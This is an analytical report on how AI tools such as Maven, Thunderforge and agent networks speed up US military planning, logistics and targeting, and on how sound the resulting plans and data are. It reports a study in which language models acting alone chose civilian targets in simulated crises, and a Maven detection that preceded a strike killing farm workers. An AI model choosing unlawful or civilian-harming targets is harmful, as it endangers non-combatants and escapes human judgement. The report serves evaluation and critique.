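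Stanley also asked whether American supply chains could support that rate for months or years, and called it a challenge. The bottleneck had moved from finding targets to replacing weapons. Some of the pressure also moved to the people who check targets. After American forces hit a school in Iran, the news outlet Defense One (2026) concluded that Maven had let targeting outpace human checking.

### Keeping the guns supplied

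Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco anticipated the same problem for the artillery, which will run out of ammunition sooner if it fires faster. They propose extending Maven to cover resupply. The full tool does not exist yet, so the savings below are forecasts.

Resupply begins with a forecast of how much ammunition each unit will need. Planners base it on the expected fighting and the list of planned targets, which is already in Maven. If the forecast is linked to that list, planners don't have to request the list and copy it.

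Units report what they have, how fast they are using it and what they will need over the next one to three days. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Army programmers are building an app to replace them, which should end the need to retype the data. But a tired sergeant will still have to count the shells and enter the number, and do so more often if headquarters wants live data. The Marine Corps has similarly ordered its units to file situation reports through a new app in Maven, the news site DefenseScoop reported in 2026. In both cases, headquarters saves time partly by moving data entry to the units.

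Next, the staff checks the reports, asks the depots what is available and writes an order. The proposed tool would keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send. This would remove most of the compiling. But a sergeant's wrong count would also go into the draft without anyone at headquarters having handled the number, so an error that a clerk might once have caught could go unnoticed.

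The last step is a delivery plan. Planners match lorries and drivers to loads, choose roads, and agree the timing with every commander whose ground the convoy will cross. Companies such as UPS and Amazon solve the scheduling part in minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that UPS doesn't deliver off-road or under fire. Army engineers are working on route-planning tools for those conditions. Software can remove hours of calculation from this step, but commanders along the route still have to agree, and the driving takes just as long.

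### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

CSET's second, larger case is the Joint Air Tasking Cycle, which American air planners use for most deliberate strikes. The cycle produces an air tasking order listing every mission for one 24-hour flying day. Work starts 72 hours before that day begins, so even if nothing goes wrong, a strike comes three or four days after the commander's guidance. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War. In 2003 it repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq and wanted a couple of dozen known targets hit sooner. A separate process handles targets found during the fighting, but it relies on a small number of aircraft held on alert.

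The table lists the planning stages and sorts the savings CSET expects by whether they remove friction or move it elsewhere. No AI planning tool yet covers the whole cycle.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day | Product | Likely effect of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Written priorities | CSET did not examine this stage |
| Target development | 60–36 | Ranked list of targets | Removes copying and version errors; the checking of targets remains |
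| Weaponeering | 48–18, together with allocation | A weapon and a unit for each target | Moves data collection to the squadrons |
| Allocation | 48–18, together with weaponeering | One schedule for all aircraft | Removes most of the calculation; review remains |
| Order production | 18–12 | The order and its supporting documents | Removes most of the typing; approval remains |

During target development, several commands keep the target list in spreadsheets and slides. Secrecy rules and poor connections often prevent them from working on a single copy. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another uses last night's file, aircraft may bomb the building. A shared list prevents this error. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also expect this stage to need far fewer staff, but they infer this from the 18th Airborne Corps, so their estimate has the same weaknesses as the 20-against-2,000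 comparison.

Weaponeering means choosing the weapon for the effect the commander wants. Closing a building temporarily takes a different bomb from destroying what is inside it. To keep the job manageable, squadrons promise a fixed number of flights a day with standard weapon loads, and planners contact them when a target needs something special. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want software to show which aircraft, crews and weapons are available, but they do not expect it to choose weapons reliably. Showing availability would save the planner a call, but the squadron would have to keep its entries current.

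Allocation fits all the missions together, including those of the tankers that refuel the bombers and the aircraft that escort them or jam enemy radar. This is an optimisation problem, and software could produce a schedule in minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the stage to take a few hours including review, instead of the current 12 to 18. They infer the current figure from a 2005 dissertation by three air force officers. Order production then adds call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times. This takes six hours now, but with software it would take only as long as someone needs to read and approve the result.

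If allocation fell to three hours and order production to one, planners would save roughly 14 to 20 hours, shortening the 72-hour cycle to between 52 and 58 hours. To get it down to a single day, they would also have to set priorities and check targets faster, and shorten the last twelve hours, when squadrons already have the order and are preparing to fly. Those stages depend much more on people's judgement and physical work.

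The tools may help more with late changes. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day because adding a target means taking an aircraft from another mission, which disrupts the plans for its tanker, its escort and the other aircraft sharing them. People can rarely work through all these effects in time, but a program can do so quickly and offer the commander several workable plans. This removes an obstacle at headquarters, though some of the disruption would move to crews who have to replan a mission and mechanics who have to change the bombs on an aircraft.

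### Why the data are harder to get than the software

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the main obstacle in both cases is access to data, especially data about one's own forces. In their example, a target needs four cruise missiles of a certain type. A squadron has two available pilots and two F-35 fighters that can carry two missiles each, but pilots need a special qualification to fire them. If the pilots' qualifications aren't in the database, the scheduling program can't determine whether they may fire the missiles, and somebody has to ask the squadron.

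The answer is in a squadron's own files, and units also keep their own records of ammunition stocks, lorries, drivers and spare parts. Officers at nearly every command the two researchers contacted joked that Microsoft Office was their primary weapon system. American forces have become good at sharing intelligence and the positions of friendly units, but have made little progress in sharing these records. Colonel Hale's Victorian definition of fog included ignorance of one's own side, and much of that ignorance now arises because the information is kept in spreadsheets that aren't shared.

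Those who keep the records hold on to them because they worry that outsiders will misread the numbers, miss their limitations or find mistakes. A Pentagon review called for common data standards twenty years ago, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to open their data. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looks to AI, other tech to help tackle contested logistics challenges* (2026), Brent Ingraham, the army's acquisition chief, named access to data as the way to win when an enemy attacks supply lines.

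The finding is persuasive, partly because the problem has persisted despite so many orders to fix it. One likely reason is that a squadron enters the data while a distant headquarters gets the benefit. CSET's related claim that the software presents no novel challenge needs more caution. Delivery companies have shown that the algorithms work at scale, but military planners also face an enemy trying to stop their deliveries.

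### Maven, Thunderforge and agent tools in late 2026

Maven has spread quickly. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every American combatant command (the headquarters responsible for a region or for a function such as transport) was using it by March 2026. Harper reports about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, though these figures count people with access and don't measure how much their work depends on the system. The Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). Stanley says the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes its growing use for logistics, readiness and budgets.

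One of the clearest time savings comes from Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world. During the Iran war it put data specialists on the floor of its operations centre, where they built about 33 small applications in two weeks. One of them summarises the past day's movements and late arrivals for the commander in about 15 seconds. This used to take a team of four or five people hours, according to the command's AI chief in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). The tool removes the work of compiling the summary, though the specialists' work offsets some of the labour saved. The old team also had to read the records to summarise them, and could notice an odd one while doing so.

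Other tools do more than summarise. Thunderforge, a program of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, serves the Pacific and European commands. DefenseScoop reported that officials wanted it to digest planning documents, draft plans and orders, and wargame courses of action. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports a test in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups and produced work of equal or better quality. The use of control groups makes this stronger evidence than most, but the item does not name the research organisation that ran the test or explain how it judged quality.

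Scale AI sells such agents, and its advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* applies the same percentage to planning as a whole. The reported test covered only mission analysis, one of the seven steps. If mission analysis takes three hours of an eight-hour planning process, a 36 per cent cut saves about 65 minutes, or 14 per cent of the total. For the total to fall by 36 per cent, the other six steps would have to save the remaining 22 percentage points.

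In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a series of tasks by itself. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises agents that scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". The agents do not select or strike targets on their own. If they work as promised, commanders will wait much less for a first set of options, but checking each option will take as long as before.

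Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports the software executive Vishal Sikka's argument that language models must fail at tasks that need more computation than they can perform for each word they produce. This limit matters less when a model can write out its intermediate work or hand a calculation to an ordinary program, as agents do. A defence intelligence official said that staff across the department are building their own agents, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Supervising these agents is new work that someone has to do before a commander can rely on the options they produce.

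Officials who use AI planning tools disagree about how much the tools can do. The heads of Transportation Command and Strategic Command said in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) that AI gives them better options sooner, but they offered no measurements. Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to the army's intelligence staff, said in November that target recognition had proved useful and taken a huge burden off analysts, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). His distinction fits the time savings so far, which are largest where people were searching, copying or scheduling.

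### Delta and Chinese systems

Ukraine's Delta, the closest foreign counterpart to Maven, is an online battlefield map on which Ukrainian units share drone video and reports of enemy positions. Like Maven, it saves time by putting scattered information in one place. This removes some telephoning and copying, but Delta still depends on front-line units to report what they see. Delta has had to work against an enemy who jams and deceives, a harder test than the exercises behind Maven's staffing claim. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give no comparable figure for the staff or time Delta saves.

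They describe China as experimenting with decision-support systems for both battlefield units and senior commanders. One of their sources is *China's Military AI Wish List*, an earlier CSET study of Chinese military procurement. Procurement requests show what the Chinese army wants to buy, but not whether its staffs now plan faster or who has taken on the work.

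## How sound are the plans that AI produces?

A program that drafts ten courses of action in eight seconds helps a commander only if some of them would work. A sound plan achieves the mission with the available forces, stays within the law, and still works when the enemy reacts and the usual breakdowns occur. Researchers have mostly tested one of these requirements at a time, by running plans in a game, asking officers to judge them, or checking them against a list of points a good staff would have noticed.

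### COA-GPT and its score in a game

COA-GPT, the prototype whose scoring Gallitelli criticised, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 Vision when the input included a map. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) instructed the model through a prompt, without retraining it. The prompt cast it as a commander's assistant and listed some doctrine, such as the six forms of manoeuvre and the three basic defensive tasks. They then gave it the exact position of every unit on both sides and the mission, which was to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. For each plan, the model returned a name, a short description of the strategy and one command per friendly unit. Each command told the unit either to move to a point on the map, fighting whatever it met, or to attack a particular enemy unit.

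The two researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy units. They generated five plans for each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. They compared the results with those of a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times, and of earlier programs that had learned it by trial and error, one of them over 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT, working from text alone, beat the earlier programs on average. Its best version scored 3.4 per cent below the expert, but COA-GPT lost more friendly units than either the expert or the earlier programs.

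That 3.4 per cent is hard to interpret. The expert steered the units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start and could not change it afterwards. But the highest-scoring versions had advice from a person, which in the second round included splitting the main force to attack both enemy artillery units, so much of the tactics came from the adviser. The game is also mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan give nearly the same result, and the fifty runs amount to little more than five trials.

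Because the score weighs friendly and enemy losses equally, a plan that destroys 17 enemy units and loses ten of its own does no better than an otherwise equal plan that destroys ten and loses three. The score leaves out time, ammunition and civilians. The enemy's ground units held fixed positions at the crossings, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. Goecks and Waytowich wanted a more realistic opponent in later work. Their experiment showed that a general-purpose model from early 2024 could, within seconds, turn a written mission into commands a game would carry out, but it has little bearing on today's models.

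### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force compared machines with serving officers and airmen in three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each experiment, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for one planning task. The Air Force has not said which companies or models produced the results, and some of the tools may not have used a language model.

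After the first sprint, in April, the Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made. In the second, in July, seven teams worked on software to pick the best available weapon for a given target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced answers in under ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than people working alone, and was about as accurate.

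Days later, Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the sprints, gave reporters a less favorable account. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him as saying that the machines produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, but that the machines' options "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports the same remarks but gives the machines' time as ten seconds.

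The general and the press release could both be right if the human options failed just as often, but neither account gives the number of workable human options. The only percentage given for the machines is for one algorithm, whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time. The department says a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If only 70 per cent of those were valid, about 90 solutions per problem would be invalid. An officer who spent a minute on each of the 6,000 would need 100 hours. Officers would therefore look only at the top few, and the software's ranking would matter far more than the number of options.

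In the third sprint, in September, people and machines had to produce whole courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a navy ship adrift without power. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article by Henley from an Air Force public affairs office, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were workable. The machines took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were workable.

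These are the strongest published numbers in favour of machine planning, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained their limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody received about 20 pages of briefing, which they forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the best tool had cleaned every spreadsheet and reworked the written documents so that its software could use them. Its developers had therefore done some of the work before the timing began.

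The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, and Henley does not say what share of the other tools' plans were workable. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays manually. Since the general's example from July was about cloud, the 97 per cent figure is weak evidence that developers had fixed that kind of mistake. Still, staffs in a real crisis are also often rushed and facing problems beyond their expertise, and a tool that does well in those conditions is useful. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

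He also pointed out that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If software had an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each step right, and nobody corrected its errors, it would get all 13 right about 67 per cent of the time.

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026), two of whom work for South Korean defence bodies, propose a chain of this kind for use in South Korea. A language model would interpret the higher headquarters' plan, other models would combine images, speech and text into an estimate of the enemy, and wargaming software suited to the size of the unit would test the candidate plans. They warn that a wrong prediction of the enemy's plan would spoil the manoeuvre plan built on it. The paper reports no trial of the design, and they note that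 public evaluations of complete systems remain limited.

In May 2026 the Air Force began joining steps together in an experiment called MASH, which combined tools for three steps. One captain said that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they could finish five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice by then. Henley's article on the experiment, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, does not report what share of the plans were workable. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, also by Henley, doesn't report this either for a further sprint in July 2026, which used game theory and moved towards ambiguous problems without a perfect answer. Those problems are closer to the ones in war, but it is also harder to define what counts as a workable plan for them.

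### Unlawful targets and missing judgements

A plan can be militarily workable and still be unlawful. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 in charge of countries in 90 simulated crises across three regions. He counted how often they chose civilian targets, or targets with both civilian and military uses, and scored strikes by the harm they would do to non-combatants. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a test asking each model for a single decision would have missed.

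Drinkall compared three models with each other but not with officers, and the models acted alone, so no human could refuse a strike. He does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The three models are now old, and newer ones appear to do better, though they were tested on a different task.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 anonymised scenarios from wars since 1945. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92 per cent of the points where a legal limit applied, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied at only 31 to 38.5 per cent, which matters for units that lose their link to a data centre. Most violations occurred because the model failed to detect that a limit applied.

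Li and colleagues also scored the tactics from 0 to 1 on choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84, with 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities. Its score fell to 0.48 when 40 per cent of the tactical data were contradictory. Three of the nine tested models served as judges, using checklists written by experts in military law. On 27 sample cases, the judges' assessments matched those of human experts 85 to 93 per cent of the time, but this check concerned legal violations, so it gives less support to the tactical scores. No human planners took the test for comparison.

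The most detailed test of recent models, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), covers only mission analysis. The team, mostly from Scale AI, gave 20 models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some of which were incomplete or contradicted each other. The models had to write briefs of at most 3,000 words. Planning experts prepared 1,257 items to check, such as whether a brief names the allies who have offered help. A brief earns 9, 5 or 2 points for each requirement it meets, depending on the requirement's importance, and loses 5 or 9 for each listed mistake.

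Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored highest, with 62 per cent of items right and 0.574 of the available points. Grok 4.6 scored 0.540 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514, though differences this small between adjacent models may be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest listed mistakes, 3.1 per brief, but ranked fifth on coverage. The ranking therefore depends on whether a commander is more concerned about omissions or false statements.

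The researchers sorted the failed requirements by the judge's explanations. They classed 60 per cent as outright omissions and under 2 per cent as wrong or unsupported content, and left 28 per cent unclassified. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote "willing regional partners". That phrase would not alarm a reader, but a staff could not plan from it. The models did best on constraints, where they met 72 per cent of requirements, and worst on the information a commander would still need before deciding, where they met 31 per cent. The river brigade, for example, might receive a brief that repeats the deadline correctly but doesn't say that somebody must measure the river again.

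The grading has weaknesses. A language model, GPT-5.6, marked every brief, and it agreed with the majority of four human planners on 78 per cent of a sample of verdicts. The planners agreed with one another only moderately. None of them wrote a brief, because writing one takes a team a week or more, so nobody knows how a human staff would score. The word limit also lowered the models' scores, since GPT-6 Astra scored 0.078 higher without it.

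### Do language models lack causal reasoning?

A common objection to planning with language models is that they learn which events tend to appear together in text, while a planner has to know what would happen if the force acted differently. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which language models struggled to work out what an action requires and what it changes.

An invented record of 200 river crossings shows why the distinction matters. Of 100 night crossings, 80 succeeded, against 50 of 100 by day. Crossing at night looks much safer. But commanders had mostly chosen night when the far bank was empty:

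| | Far bank empty | Far bank held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 72 of 80 succeeded | 8 of 20 succeeded | 80 of 100 |
| Day | 18 of 20 succeeded | 32 of 80 succeeded | 50 of 100 |

Crossings succeeded 90 per cent of the time against an empty bank and 40 per cent of the time against a held bank, both by day and by night. Ordering a night crossing would therefore gain nothing, but a human or machine planner who knew only the totals would expect it to help. The objection goes further where there is no record at all, such as when an enemy tries a new trick. On this view, a model trained on the past has nothing to work from.

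The results for 2026 models do not fit the strong form of the objection, which is that language models can only repeat what they have read. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wrote new documents for their study and kept them off the public internet. They marked 36 per cent of the requirements as judgements that appear in no document and that a planner must infer. The models met 33 per cent of these. General knowledge of doctrine probably helped, but the models could not have learned from it what a new set of documents implies about a particular crisis.

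There is good evidence for a weaker claim, that the models infer unreliably. They met 58 per cent of requirements that a single document stated outright and 49 per cent of those that required combining several facts, so inference was the hardest part. In one scenario, American forces must protect civilians in Cuba, and the brief should explain how protecting them would weaken the regime. Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of killings in another, but never connected protecting civilians to the regime's loss of control.

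Lack of room or time is a poor explanation for the models' weakness on information needs and future decisions, because the weakness persisted in briefs that never reached the word limit, and more reasoning effort made no consistent difference. But leaving out a link doesn't show that a model can't find it, and the model might well supply it if an officer asked directly. There were also no human briefs for comparison, so human staffs may miss the same things.

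The September DASH also tested people and machines in situations for which neither had prepared, and the best tool did about twice as well as the people. However, the task was easier than a truly novel problem. The briefing listed each weapon's chance of defeating a given target, so the tool only had to combine known effects.

A planning program can also get causal knowledge from outside the language model, by running a plan in a simulation and recording what changes. Huang and colleagues divide planning among several language-model agents, check the plan against hard limits such as ammunition, and then run it in a combat simulator. Compared with generating a plan with a language model in one step, this raised mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut operational costs by 41.7 per cent. The gain came from using language models differently, so a limit found by testing a single prompt may not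 apply to a whole system. The soundness of these plans still depends heavily on how well the simulator represents war.

### How a simulation without friction favours brittle plans

Suppose the river brigade has a fast plan worth 100 points if it works, and a slower one worth 80. The fast plan needs five things to happen on time, such as the lorries arriving and the guns being ready. The slower plan depends on the same five things but has enough spare time and equipment to still work if any one of them fails. In a simulation where everything happens on time, the fast plan scores 100 and the slower one scores 80.

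If each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the ranking changes. The fast plan works only if all five succeed, which happens 59 per cent of the time, so it is worth 59 points on average. The slower plan works if no more than one fails, which happens 92 per cent of the time, so it is worth about 73 points and now ranks above the fast plan.

Flaws in a simulation matter more when software searches for the highest-scoring plan. If the simulation has no breakdowns, a spare lorry or an extra hour lowers the score and never raises it, so the search removes them. The highest-scoring of thousands of plans is likely to depend heavily on things the simulation wrongly treats as certain. COA-GPT's setting had this weakness, because every position was known and the enemy barely reacted.

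Plans can also look better than they are when the simulated enemy is passive. Huang and colleagues say that testing against a scripted opponent can turn into one-sided target practice. When they replaced a rule-based opponent with one that predicts where important units will go and moves its defences to meet them, the opponent's average suppression of the plans rose by 31.8 per cent. *AdvPlan-Bench* (2026) reports a smaller effect across 150 invented scenarios. With the plans held fixed, the advantage score fell from 0.518 against one random reply to 0.486 when the opponent could pick the best of eight. A commander who sees a plan's score therefore also needs to know how well the simulated enemy could respond.

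A summary can mislead the commander even when the simulation behind it is good. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, had DeepSeek-R1-70B and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models write reports on simulated battles. Human and machine judges marked the reports, with a fifth of the marks available for attractive layout. This is a reasonable way to judge a report, but a well-presented report on a bad plan could still score highly.

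Adding random breakdowns to a simulation helps only if they resemble real ones. In the river example, the five failures were independent. If heavy rain causes all five together, with the same 10 per cent chance, both plans work 90 per cent of the time and the fast one again scores higher, by 90 points to 72. Protection against a single failure is then useless, and the brigade would do better with a plan that uses the hard road.

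## How does unreliable information pass through an AI system?

A plan that does well in a good simulation can still fail because the information behind it is wrong. Before information reaches the commander's screen, a soldier or a camera observes something, an analyst or a model labels it, a database stores the label, fusion software merges it with other records, and a language model may summarise the result. Doubt about the observation can be lost at any of these steps, even if nobody lies or breaks a rule. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that AI does more than automate existing work because it spreads thinking across people, data, models, interfaces and institutions. As a result, the analyst who hesitated over a blurred picture may never speak to the officer who uses the label.

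Suppose the river brigade wants to know about a long, low building beside the southern bend. Its database has an old entry for an ammunition depot there.

### Old records and missing ones

A record of a building usually gives its position, its use and a date. The position stays correct for as long as the building stands, but the use can change in a week.

Suppose a site like this has a 2 per cent chance each year of changing its use, a rate invented for illustration. The chance that its label is still correct after ten years is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82, so a ten-year-old record has about an 18 per cent chance of being out of date. After twenty years the chance is about 33 per cent. The coordinates remain exact, so a missile would still hit the recorded building, and a planner may take the precise grid reference as a sign that the record is reliable.

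Nobody knows how often potential targets change use, and the rate must vary a great deal. A dry dock rarely becomes anything else, but an army can take over a village school overnight. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. A planning tool connected to a database with records that old can deliver an outdated label in seconds. The central target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

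Software can also make an old record look new. If a program copies the depot entry into another system and stamps it with the date of the copy, an officer who sorts by date will find it near the top, though nobody has looked at the building since the original entry was made.

Missing records are harder to notice, because there is nothing on the screen to question. A blank patch on a digital map may mean that a drone searched the ground and found nothing, or that no drone went there. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a CSET study of the limits of decision support, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) note that units with poor communications may not send their position or status. Other records exist but are in the wrong database. According to the Los Angeles Times, as cited by The Decoder, at least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target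 database.

The opposite fault is too much data from one source. Probasco and colleagues warn that a single sensor can supply so much of the data on an area that people and computers both rely on it too heavily. Five hundred frames of the depot's roof from one drone all show the same angle on the same afternoon, so they look like more evidence than they are.

### Several reports from one source

Three reports now describe the building as a military site. How much they should reassure the brigade depends on where they came from, as a second example with invented numbers shows.

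Assume the staff starts at even odds, one to one, that the site is military. Each report favours "military" by four to one, which means that such a report is four times as likely to appear if the site is military as if it is civilian. A source would have this value if it reported "military" for 80 per cent of military sites and for 20 per cent of civilian ones. If the three sources make their mistakes independently, the staff multiplies the odds by four each time:

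1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Odds of 64 to 1 are a probability of 64/65, or 98.5 per cent. The three lines on the screen would look the same if all three reports copied one database, but the second and third would then add no evidence, and the odds would stay at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The chance that the building is civilian would be 20 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent, about thirteen times as high.

Sources can share an error without copying each other. Two analysts may work from the same outdated map, and two recognition models may have learned from the same mislabelled pictures. The correct probability then lies between 80 and 98.5 per cent, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how much the sources overlap.

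Language models make copying easier. If a model summarises the depot record and an officer files the summary as a new document, a later search may find two documents instead of one. A third appears when another headquarters summarises the summary. Clausewitz worried about false reports that support each other and add detail, and software can now produce them from a single entry made in good faith. Provenance records would let a program count original sources instead of documents, but they fail when somebody pastes the text into a slide without its source.

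### Conditions unlike the training data

A model learns from examples, and its results become less reliable when the world differs from those examples. Researchers call this data shift, or distribution shift. Probasco and colleagues describe how civilian models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020 because the pandemic had changed people's habits. They also warn that a program for finding flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks very different.

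Distribution shift hides uncertainty because a model trained without images of snow still returns a label and a score in the usual form. Operators sometimes notice that results have got worse, as the soldiers testing Maven did when the weather changed, but Probasco and colleagues caution that they cannot always do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that nobody can reliably predict how such software will behave outside its training conditions. Carmakers have the same problem. Pettersen and Zhu (2026) note that rain, fog, snow and poor light can significantly reduce object detection performance in driverless cars, and that the industry has no standard way to measure when detection becomes unsafe.

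The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are nearly three years old. According to Nordot, Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. Soldiers therefore got about one tank in six wrong without Maven. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* repeats the two main figures and adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts, which would help to explain the result in snow. A fair comparison would also need the soldiers' score in snow, since people see badly in it too.

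Earlier figures for Maven's accuracy seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report of about 80 per cent accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building, one week into the first combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect.

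The same model can have two different accuracy figures, because "accuracy" can mean the share of real objects that a model finds or the share of its detections that are right. Suppose a model finds 90 of every 100 rocket launchers and mistakes one lorry in 100 for a launcher. In an area with 100 launchers and 1,000 lorries, it makes 90 correct detections and 10 false ones, so 90 per cent of its detections are right. In an area with 10 launchers and 10,000 lorries, the same model makes 9 correct detections and 100 false ones, so only about 8 per cent are right. The brigade would therefore learn little from a single accuracy figure on a data sheet unless it came with a description of the test area.

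Newer public figures are scarce. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in January 2023, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the system tells objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, acknowledged in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that everyone wants a report card, and said that there are some metrics. NGA has also started to accredit models against formal criteria, with a standard information card for each. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the first two models passed, one of them from Maven. Image recognition has improved since 2024, so the 60 per cent figure is not a sound estimate of Maven's current performance, but the accreditation results are unpublished and outsiders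 have no better number.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. This makes accreditation even more important.

Even a correct label may leave out the most important fact. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm workers and blew off the right arm of a third. Shabibi (2026) recounts this in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, drawing partly on Manson's book. A test of recognition accuracy would count the detection as a success because there was a vehicle, but the label held no information about who was inside.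 The US military rejected the surviving man's claim and never released the results of a second review, so it is unclear what else the commander knew.

The same investigation looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) finds no evidence that it reduced harm there. Strikes and civilian deaths rose after it arrived, though Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes that policy changes contributed. The figures count against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they cannot show that recognition errors caused the deaths.

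### Confidence scores that mislead

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is true. If a model gives 200 detections a score of 0.9 and 180 of them are correct, its scores are well calibrated at that level. If only 140 are correct, the score should have been 0.7. A user cannot tell from one detection whether the scores are well calibrated. Somebody has to find out what was really there for many detections and compare the results with the scores.

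In war the second task is often impossible. Analysts may learn what was under the trees after a strike, but they seldom learn the truth about sites the staff dismissed, so most of the cases they can check are ones the staff acted on. Calibration also depends on conditions. A model that was well calibrated in summer may still give detections a score of 0.9 in January, when only half of them are correct. The published figures for Maven measure accuracy, so users can't tell from them how far to trust a score.

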